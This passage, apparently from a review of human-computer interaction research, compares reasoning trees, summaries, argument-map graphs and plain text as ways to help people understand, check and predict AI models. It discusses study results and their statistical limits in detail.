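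Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the related nodes. These links are based on similar meaning, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the links don't show which part of the reasoning caused the sentence.

The study had 16 participants, all regular chatbot users. Eleven of them rarely or never read a model's reasoning. Each used Hippo for one personal dilemma and plain text for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent any help. Participants could also edit the plain text, because Hippo would predictably have given them more control than text they couldn't change.

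Participants rated both systems from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Helpful layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
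| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

The last four differences aren't significant. After a strict correction for nine comparisons, only the differences in control and in making sense of the topics would still be significant.

Hippo's questions may have mattered as much as its tree. Every participant answered some of the questions, but they rarely edited other nodes while the tree was growing. With plain text, only four participants typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Plain text with the same questions might have worked nearly as well, but the study didn't test it.

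People said they felt more aware of the assumptions, but nobody asked them to list any. Personal dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether Hippo helps people notice bad reasoning. Seven people became more cautious about the answer and seven became less cautious. One of the less cautious people trusted the answer to reflect their feedback.

Hippo also lets the user close a branch and see a summary in its place. No participant did this while the tree was growing, and only three did so afterwards, mainly to look back over the reasoning. Participants said they wanted to see every step as it appeared. However, a financial analyst who later used Hippo to think through buying a company closed each branch as it grew.

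The order in which the tree grows may explain part of this. Hippo finishes everything under one topic before it shows the next, so readers get the details before the overview, the reverse of Shneiderman's rule. One participant suggested starting with the main topics and letting people expand them. The study used a tree that starts open, so it doesn't show whether people would expand one that starts closed.

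### Stopping at the summary

A reader who stops at the summary will miss any detail that contradicts it. Many readers will at least start with the summary, as the experts who tried ReTrace did.

A good summary score can hide a serious problem in the details. FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether a job-matching system treats groups fairly, starts with an overall score for each group, which is a weighted sum of four fairness measures. If the weights are equal, a group with three perfect measures and a fourth at 48% would still score 87%. The reader can see the four measures beside the score, hover over one for a short explanation, or click it for a detailed graph.

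Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, logged how 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used the FairAware dashboard. Such logs are rare in research on layered explanations. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to do so. But their activity didn't predict how well they understood the dashboard, or how well they thought they understood it. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. So designers can't assume that people who open the details understand them.

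Even when the details are already on the screen, people may not read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. As an attention check, one explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

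That check was harsh because it came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice. People took about 1.8 times as long to make their final choice when the AI disagreed with them. This suggests that surprise makes people read more closely, which is sensible, but readers have little reason to check the detail beneath a summary if its error matches what they already believe.

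Reading quickly didn't seem to do much harm in this study. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because the slower ones were harder cases. But Spillner and colleagues had set the AI to be right 73% of the time, and people's final choices were right 72.3% of the time. On average, then, people did no better than if they had always followed the AI, even though explanations are supposed to help them oversee it.

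A display can reduce the risk by marking a closed node when something underneath disagrees with it. ReasonDiag, for example, outlines a final answer in red because of an error many steps earlier. A written summary like Hippo's gives no such warning unless the language model that writes it happens to mention the problem. Di Castro and Bertini's pie charts do show the disagreement. If the manager closes the question about missed payments, the new leaf approves everyone who reaches it, but a third of its pie still has the colour for "refuse".

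## Diagrams compared with text

After deciding how much of an explanation to show, a designer must choose between a diagram and text. The loan tree could be drawn as boxes joined by lines or written as a list of four sentences, with the same rules in both. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, worked out when the diagram should be easier to use.

Larkin and Simon call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The displays are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. A diagram and a text description are often informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Text presents its statements in sequence, whereas a diagram gives each one a place on the page, so a reader who looks at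 one spot takes in everything there.

One of Larkin and Simon's examples is a physics problem in which two weights hang from three pulleys, and the solver has to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. The solution takes seven small steps, such as noticing that two stretches of rope pass over the same pulley and so have the same tension. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of formal statements and counted how many a simple program would examine to find what each step needs. The total was 138. The first step took 25 because the program had to read the whole list to make sure that no other rope supported the first weight. In the diagram, the next rope or pulley is always beside the last one, so the same seven steps need hardly any searching.

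A diagram can also make things easier to recognise. A geometry problem might describe two lines that cross between a pair of parallel lines, then require a proof about "the two triangles". The description never lists the triangles, so a reader who has only the text must construct them, while anyone who draws the lines sees the triangles at once. The reasoning takes the same number of steps with or without the diagram.

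The wallet problem from earlier shows how this applies to a reasoning trace. Its last step subtracts $95 from $100. To check the $95, a reader has to find the $50, $15 and $30 that went into it, and to check the $30, they need the line about the grandparents giving twice as much as the parents. A node-link diagram joins each amount to the ones it came from, so the reader has less to search for. This helps only a little here because the whole solution fits in a few lines, but it could help a lot in a 97-step calculation.

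The count of 138 comes from a program, not from timing people. Larkin and Simon also don't claim that every diagram helps. A diagram has to place together the things that readers use together, and readers have to know how to reason from it. A tangle of long crossing lines fails the first condition, which is why ReTrace's designers dropped their node-link diagram. On the second, physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon reply that students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from diagrams would find them largely useless.

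### Finding errors in school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested a diagram against text on 125 university students. The students checked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a confusion of units. Each student saw one of four formats:

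- **Plain text:** the steps in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Stepped text:** the same steps, one at a time.
- **Stepped code:** each step as a line of simplified program code.
- **Graph:** a node-link diagram of the amounts and the operations connecting them, with some text underneath.

The last three formats also keep the problem and a short summary of its key numbers on the screen beside the solution, show each quantity in its own colour throughout, and have buttons that let the student move back and forth through the steps.

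Each student checked ten solutions, of which one was correct and nine contained an error. They decided whether each solution was right and, if not, named the faulty step.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Stepped code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
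| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three newer formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time.

In judging solutions, the graph beat plain text by about 12 points, and stepped text beat it by seven without any diagram. The remaining five points or so could be chance, because the differences among the three newer formats aren't significant. The same goes for finding the faulty step, where the graph beat plain text by 19 points and stepped text beat it by 13. With only about 31 students per group, the study may have been too small to confirm a real advantage for the graph. The results support the shared colours, summary and buttons more strongly than the diagram, but they don't show which of those features helped.

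Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than any group did. The first column therefore partly measures how suspicious the students were. The second column is better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't reveal which step is wrong. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about whether a format makes people reject sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people out.

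The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken. Three measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The paper gives separate results for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

### The same argument as a map and as text

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, gave two groups well-organised versions of the same content. The language model GPT-5.4 built an argument map for the answer to a puzzle. Premises in the map support or count against intermediate conclusions, which lead to a final one. One group saw the map as a graph, and the other saw its full sentences as text with headings and bullet points.

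Ten people tried an early version of the graph and found that boxes containing whole sentences felt like "reading the text again". One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. In the final version, each box shows only a few keywords, and pointing at it brings up the full sentence. Colours distinguish support from objections, and readers can open and close branches.

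The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the answers to argue for, including some wrong ones, so the maps aren't records of how a model reached a decision. The experiment tests whether people can judge an AI's argument, and its results don't depend on how faithfully such arguments usually reflect a model's reasoning.

The 204 participants, recruited online, each worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In a typical hard verbal puzzle, they had to order seven objects using a set of clues. In the visual puzzles, they had to find the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Each person did 15 puzzles, ten of them hard. For each puzzle, they gave an answer, read an argument and then gave a final answer. In five puzzles, one easy and four hard, the argument supported a wrong answer.

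This table shows the effect of the graph relative to the text, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a significant difference. Figures marked "about" are derived from other estimates in the paper.

| | All verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument (over-trust) | −14.4* | −19.9* | about +11 |
| Rejected a wrong argument and found the right answer | +12.7* | +18.2* | −23.3* |
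| Rejected a correct argument | about +3 | not given | +18.6* |
| Accepted correct arguments and rejected wrong ones | about +3 | +5.7 | −16.5* |

On hard verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-trust by about 20 percentage points, so on average people followed nearly one fewer of the four wrong arguments they each saw. This is one of the clearest benefits of a diagram in this area of research, because the text version had the same content and a sensible layout.

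People's overall judgement of verbal arguments improved by only about three points (bottom row), because two thirds of the arguments were correct and the graph didn't help people accept those. If the small rise in rejected correct arguments is real, the graph would do more harm than good with an AI that is wrong less than about 15% of the time, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But that rise could easily be due to chance, and in many settings following a wrong argument is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

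Wang and colleagues found no benefit from graphs on easy verbal puzzles and suggest that a graph helps only when the reasoning is hard enough. The comparison is weak because each person saw only one wrong argument for an easy puzzle.

The benefit also depended on the reader. People who said they enjoy hard thinking followed wrong verbal arguments about 20 points less often with the graph, while the others showed no reliable difference. Across both kinds of puzzle, the more people enjoyed hard thinking, the more the graph reduced their over-trust, but also the more it led them to reject correct arguments. The graph may have worked partly by making them more critical of everything they read.

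### Why the graph failed on visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with Larkin and Simon's idea that a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. A verbal puzzle consists of clues and the conclusions that follow from them, so each box can hold one inference and the lines can show what that inference depends on. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the picture, but the graph describes it in phrases about sizes and shades, and the reader has to remember the grid while reading the boxes. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the picture itself, which would have put the reasons next to the evidence.

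That reasonably explains why the graph worked badly, but it doesn't fully explain why it was worse than text. The text also described the pictures in words, and about a quarter of the people who commented on it asked for marks on the images too. If the only problem were that the explanation was separate from the picture, both formats should have worked badly.

The keywords may have contributed, since the graph both changed the layout and hid the full sentences until the reader pointed at a box. People spent 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle with the graph, compared with 36.7 seconds with the text. Some may have read only the keywords, which can leave out an exact shade or size that decides the puzzle. On verbal puzzles, where a keyword leaves out less, the times didn't differ. The experiment didn't include a graph with full sentences or a text made of keywords, either of which would help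 to separate the effects of layout and keywords.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the graph made flawed reasoning about pictures look more credible than it was, but the evidence for this is mixed. People followed wrong arguments more often with the graph, but the increase was not significant. The clearer change was that they rejected many more correct arguments, and a display that was simply too persuasive would have led them to reject fewer of them. It seems more likely that people had trouble checking the arguments at all.

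The researchers tested only one design of argument map, and they don't conclude that diagrams are bad for visual tasks in general. All the puzzles had a single right answer that followed from the information given, but many real decisions, including whether to lend to Ana, involve uncertain evidence and competing aims that may not fit neatly into a map's separate boxes.

### How the two experiments fit together

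In both experiments, a graph helped people catch more of the errors planted in an AI's reasoning, at least when the problem was in words. The results differ on how much a graph adds to well-organised text. Mathematics students did about five points better at judging solutions with the graph than with stepped text, a difference that could be due to chance. On hard verbal puzzles, people with the graph corrected 18 points more of the errors than people given headings and bullet points.

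The difference in tasks could explain this. The school solutions had only four to seven steps, and when a step uses the result just above it, ordinary text already puts the two side by side. Working out the order of seven objects means combining clues from different places, which is where Larkin and Simon would expect a diagram to save the most searching. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how far apart the connected steps are. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, unlike the students, the puzzle solvers had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's argument.

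The 12-point lead in the mathematics experiment is over plain paragraphs, but Wang and colleagues point out that chatbots now often organise their answers into sections. A company whose chatbot already does that would probably see a smaller gain on problems like these.

### Other comparisons

A diagram can save effort without improving understanding. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) have four language models attempt a question three times each, then merge the steps that mean the same thing into one graph. A label on each step gives the number of attempts that included it, such as "said by 8 of 12". The graph shows the best-supported reasoning for the most popular answer and for its main rival.

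Eighteen graduate students used this graph, a transcript of a debate between the models, and the full text of all 12 attempts with a vote count. The questions came from law, medicine and short stories such as murder mysteries. For each question, the students had to identify the main point behind the majority's answer and where the rival reasoning split off.

| | Graph | 12 attempts and votes | Debate transcript |
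|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per question | 3.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Median effort (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant. The graph took significantly less effort than the 12 attempts. It also took less time, a difference that was close to significant (p = 0.06). Fourteen of the 18 students said they would prefer to use the graph in future.

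These displays weren't informationally equivalent, however, because the graph left out the original text and most of the merged steps. Its readers therefore had far less to read. A short written summary of the two lines of reasoning might have saved as much time, but the study didn't include one.

The students also checked 30 of the extracted steps and judged that the source text fully supported 64% of them and partly supported another 32%. The graph doesn't show readers how well each step is supported. The counts can also mislead, because several models may make the same mistake. In one medical question, six attempts named the wrong birth defect in a step, and the high count made that step look reliable. The students' questions covered the reasoning, not whether the answer was right, so the study doesn't show how such counts affect over-trust.

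*Beyond One Output* (2026) compares a graph with a list for displaying many outputs from a language model, and finds that the better format can depend on the question, even when the material is the same. When people judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied, they were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph. When they tried to understand a single set, they were about six points more accurate with the list. Both differences are significant. A plausible reason is that variety is a property of the whole set, which readers can see in the graph's shape, whereas understanding a set requires reading the outputs themselves.

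Diagrams and text may be useful for checking different things about a model's reasoning. A manager could probably tell from a diagram whether the reasoning branched in several directions, but would have to read a particular step to know whether it is sound.

*GraphTide* (2026) is about dense informative writing rather than an AI's reasoning. It adds a graph that contains smaller graphs and grows as the person reads. People took about as long to read with it as with two other systems, but they answered questions faster and better afterwards. The graph left out some relationships, which made it harder to trace connections across the text.

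### Which format people prefer

In the argument-map experiment, people were more satisfied with the format they performed worse with, on both kinds of puzzle. Those with verbal puzzles were less satisfied with the graph than with the text, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, and they found it less usable and felt they had learned less. Those with visual puzzles were more satisfied with the graph, by 0.74 points, and found it more helpful and engaging. Both groups found the graph more demanding.

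The verbal result makes sense if the graph exposed mistakes, since an explanation can be rated low because it helped people see the AI's errors. One participant said of the AI, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and had stopped trusting it to give a correct answer. Nearly a quarter of the people who used the graph on verbal puzzles tied their confidence in the design to how accurate the AI was, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. Springer and Whittaker's participants had reacted similarly to the coloured words that revealed the E-meter's errors.

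In other studies, people's preferences only partly matched their performance. The mathematics students rated the graph highest for understanding a solution and finding errors, which fits their results, but they most wanted stepped text for studying mathematics. Each student had used only one format, so none of them was choosing between formats. In *Beyond One Output*, people strongly preferred the graph for comparing sets, where it also worked better. For understanding a single set, their preferences were polarised, and the format they preferred was not significantly linked to the one they were more accurate with. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on recommender systems, in which people found graphs more usable and intuitive than lists of important features, although written explanations sometimes gave them a better understanding.

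Text can also mislead. Conklin and North cite research in which highlighting the key facts in a model's reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made wrong answers more convincing. Highlighting doesn't always mislead, since the stepped formats in the mathematics experiment also used coloured highlights, and people caught more errors with those formats.

Conklin and North argue that researchers should measure readability, preference, correctness and appropriate trust separately. They are now comparing ordinary chat, chat that also shows the raw reasoning, and a workspace that links text to a graph. They plan to count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, but have no results yet.

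Measuring only satisfaction can lead to the wrong design. A company that chose the format that satisfied people more would use text for verbal problems and argument maps for visual ones, and its users would catch fewer of the AI's errors on both.

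## Whether a tree helps people predict the model

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation works, so many researchers ask people to predict the model's behaviour instead. Trees do fairly well on such tests, although in most of them people were predicting the tree's output rather than the model's.

### A new case and a changed case

Hase and Bansal tried their two prediction tests on 32 undergraduates. One neural network classified film reviews, and another predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. The test on new cases has four steps:

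1. Study 16 cases with the network's answers but no explanations.
2. Predict the network's answers on 16 or 32 new cases.
3. Study the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the same new cases again, with no explanations in view.

The improvement between the two rounds of predictions measures how much the explanations helped. It may overstate their benefit a little, because people also see the 16 cases a second time.

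In the test on changed cases, people predict the network's answer to an altered version of a case, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original case.

In both tests, people never see an explanation of the answer they have to predict, because many explanations reveal that answer. Ana's path ends in "refuse", so anyone who sees the path can predict her result by reading the last word. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. Someone who ignored the network and always gave the correct answer to the case would therefore score only 50%.

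None of the five kinds of explanation tested was a tree. LIME, which lists the features that mattered most, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from about 71%. Explanations that compared a case with a similar known one raised accuracy on changed cases by nearly 10 points, from about 63%. No other effect was significant. With 20 comparisons in all, one significant result would be unsurprising even if no explanation helped, so the benchmark for trees is low.

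One of the failures suggests why a whole tree might do better. A method called Anchor explained the network's positive classification of a review by a single condition, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The changed version replaced that word with "teary", so the condition no longer held and the explanation gave no information about what the network would predict. A single path through a tree has the same limitation, but a whole tree also includes the branch that applies when the condition fails.

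### A car on a simulated highway

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whole trees on 231 people recruited online. The trees described the policy of a simulated car, the rule it used to choose its next action in any situation. Each person saw the same rules in one of four formats: a tree with three levels of questions, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a short program.

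Participants watched four eight-second clips of the car in traffic and chose what it would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They also rated their confidence. Then they did the same tasks again with the explanation.

When people had an explanation, those with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the basic text. These estimates adjust for how well people did beforehand.

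Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that includes confidence. Each correct prediction adds the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong one subtracts it. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Someone who got two right and two wrong without the explanation, all at 0.6, and three right and one wrong with it, all at 0.8, would score 1.6. On this measure, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the text.

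People nevertheless rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree. They rated the tree and both texts significantly easier to use than the program, so the tree's lower usefulness rating probably doesn't mean that people found it hard to use. The program put off some people with little programming experience, and one called it "functionally useless" for the task.

The results for experience are harder to interpret. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, states that people with little computer science experience predicted about 2.2 points better with the simplified text than with the tree. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and if most of the others had done 2.2 points better with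 the text, the tree could hardly have led by 2.5 points overall. More likely, the tree's lead shrinks by 2.2 points for people with little experience, which would leave the two formats roughly level for them. The 2024 paper's wording, that the text improved these people's "relative" scores, fits this reading. If so, most of the tree's advantage came from people who already knew some computer science.

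Tambwekar and colleagues also explain how a policy can be learned as a tree. The tree's nodes output probabilities, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, so reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can adjust them gradually. They then convert the trained nodes into yes-or-no questions. The tree in the experiment, however, came from a collection of policies that people had written.

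Participants could see the explanation while they predicted, which Hase and Bansal's test on new cases does not allow. This matters less here, because the display showed the whole policy and people still had to judge the traffic and find the right branch. But the test therefore measures how well people can look up an answer, not how much they have learned. No group repeated the clips without an explanation, so the experiment is better evidence of which format helps most than of how much any format helps.

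### Working beside a robot

A person who works with a machine has to predict it while doing something else. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in the video game Minecraft, where a person and a virtual robot worked together on a house. The robot gathered materials and made parts, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as small trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and another used the result to choose the robot's action.

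In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and the trees with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game with questions. They used a standard method that blanks the display, so people have to answer from memory.

People knew what was happening in the game about equally well in all three conditions. Both explanations significantly improved their understanding of the robot's current decisions. Only the trees significantly improved their answers about what it would do next, what it would do in a different situation, and what would lead it to do something useful. Those questions cover both of Hase and Bansal's tests and the How To question that Lim, Dey and Avrahami studied with decision trees. Answering from memory is better evidence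 of learning than looking up a path, though each of these trees had only three questions to remember.

Better predictions didn't lead to better teamwork. In the second experiment, another 30 people were timed building the house with the robot. All had played the game for at least 20 hours, but their speeds when building alone fell into two clusters, which Paleja and colleagues called novices (13 people) and experts (17).

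- **Novices** finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. The trees gave them no significant benefit over no explanation.
- **Experts** were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed both of the robot's trees than when it showed only the one that chose its actions.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a robot designed to cooperate, so reading about its policy took more of their attention than it was worth. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers decided how to divide them after seeing the building times. Participants overall rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, so ratings again didn't match performance.

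Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether explanations affect how readily people follow advice. They gave 286 people advice from a virtual agent on multiple-choice questions, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. One kind was a tree with three true-or-false checks. The explanations made no difference to how readily people followed the agent. People rated three kinds as significantly more explainable than a table of probabilities, but the tree wasn't one of them. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the study tests formats rather than methods of extracting a tree.

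### Trees that imitate another model

In the car and robot experiments, the tree was the policy. A surrogate tree has to help people predict something else.

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a small tree to a network's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into segments, blanks out different combinations of them, and records the network's confidence in several labels at once. Each split in the tree tests whether a segment is visible. Three segments have only eight combinations, so a tree with three levels can reproduce the network's confidences for all of them.

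LIME, by contrast, gives each segment a fixed weight for each label and adds up the weights. For one photo of an Eskimo dog, it gave the two most important segments weights of 0.4 and 0.3. But the network was 77% confident with only the first segment preserved, and also preserving the second raised this to 81%. A fixed weight can't show that the second segment mattered little once the first was there.

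In a pilot study, eight people used both methods on an image with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They answered questions such as whether the cat's presence would raise, lower or not affect the network's confidence that there was a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. All eight rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use, and LIME easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach conclude that people were overconfident about LIME. They had intended people to use the tree through an interactive display, which might have made it easier. Eight people, six of them with a background in machine learning, are too few to establish any of this.

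Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, ran a larger study with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. They extracted a 31-node tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and compared it with a list of if-then rules. Students answered significantly more questions correctly with the tree, although it was much larger than the list.

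The clearest difference was on a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, against 65% with the list. A rule in such a list applies only if all the earlier ones fail, so readers have to keep track of the exceptions, whereas in a tree they can ignore every branch that the patient doesn't reach. There was no significant difference between a tree and a decision set in a second comparison, which used a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

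The questions were about what was true "according to the decision tree", so a student could get full marks without knowing anything about the forest. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked the answers against the forest separately. All four of the tree's answers that they could check were true of the forest, compared with three of four for the rule list. Few other studies take this sensible precaution, but four questions are too few to show how often the tree would mislead someone.

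Several other studies ask people to read an answer off the explanation. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), 24 students looked up the likely prediction at a given node, and most answered everything correctly. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) turns agents' policies into trees, explains them in text, and asks people for an agent's next move "according to the explanation". *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) has people work out a game-playing agent's action by hand from a simpler policy.

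*ReShap* (2026) runs a similar test, giving 50 people a decision tree and scenes from the game Ms. Pac-Man. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the tree's action. But this tree plays better than the original policy, so the two must sometimes act differently, and someone with a perfect score could still be wrong about the original.

### Predicting a language model

Nobody seems to have tested whether an outline or diagram of a language model's reasoning helps people predict its next answer. The Graphionale experiment, for instance, tested whether people could judge an argument. The closest evidence comes from ordinary written explanations.

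Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with answers from GPT-4, by now an old model, and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of each question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

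| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Correct when the change added context | 76% | 82% |
| Correct when the change reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The overall gain is about 14 answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The explanations mainly raised people's confidence, by more than one point.

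The participants' comments suggest when an explanation helps and when it misleads. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about whether lunch is guaranteed from an explanation that mentioned programmes providing free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. In other cases, participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

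Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. Hong and Roth tested both. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from a simulated reader are therefore weak evidence of how much a person would gain.

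Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that simulated readers can predict a classifier's answers well while barely using the explanations. They balanced the cases so that the classifier was right on half of them. Always giving the true label would therefore score 50%, but language models given only the task and the category names often scored over 70%. To do that, they must have predicted at least two fifths of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same cases are hard for both. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

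One remedy is to replace names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the reader has to learn what each category means. Poché and colleagues got around this with a useless explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation method they tested. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several language models as readers.

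Other recent work also relies on simulated readers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted another model's answers to changed questions. Among explanations that pointed to parts of the input, whole sentences helped it most, and rewriting them more fluently didn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model to make the predictions and provides explanations at test time. It uses only important parts of the input as explanations, leaving out written ones because they could leak the answer. This work doesn't show whether a person would learn more from a tree.

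### Following a path without knowing the reason

A person can predict a tree's answer by following its branches as a computer does, without understanding the reasons for it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) even proposes measuring interpretability by a policy's running time and memory use, without involving people. A person can also predict wrongly because of a slip in following the path, which probably happened often in Slack and colleagues' study, where people worked through models by hand.

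What a correct prediction shows about a network depends on how the tree relates to it:

| Study | What the tree was | What people had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | The car's actual policy | The car's next actions |
| Paleja and colleagues | The robot's actual policy | The robot's actions |
| Bastani and colleagues | A copy of a forest or controller | Mostly the tree's answers |
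| *ReShap* | A stand-in for a game-playing policy | The tree's action |
| Sokol and Flach | A copy of a network's behaviour around one image | Changes in the network's confidence |

Only the last of these, with its eight participants, asked people to predict a neural network that was separate from the tree.

When the tree is a surrogate, the choice of test cases can decide the result. Someone who had memorised the loan tree would score about 95% on ordinary applicants, but only 50% on a test with the five applicants where the tree and the network disagree and five where they agree. A fair test should therefore include plenty of cases where the two disagree, hide the tree from participants, and mark their answers against the network's decisions.

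Even a good score on that test wouldn't show that someone knew the reason for a rule. For example, Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree classifies patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they have any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A student could predict every answer on that branch and wrongly conclude that nail infections protect against diabetes.

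A physician who looked at the tree knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The records were consistent with this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier visit to a doctor had a significantly higher risk than those with one.
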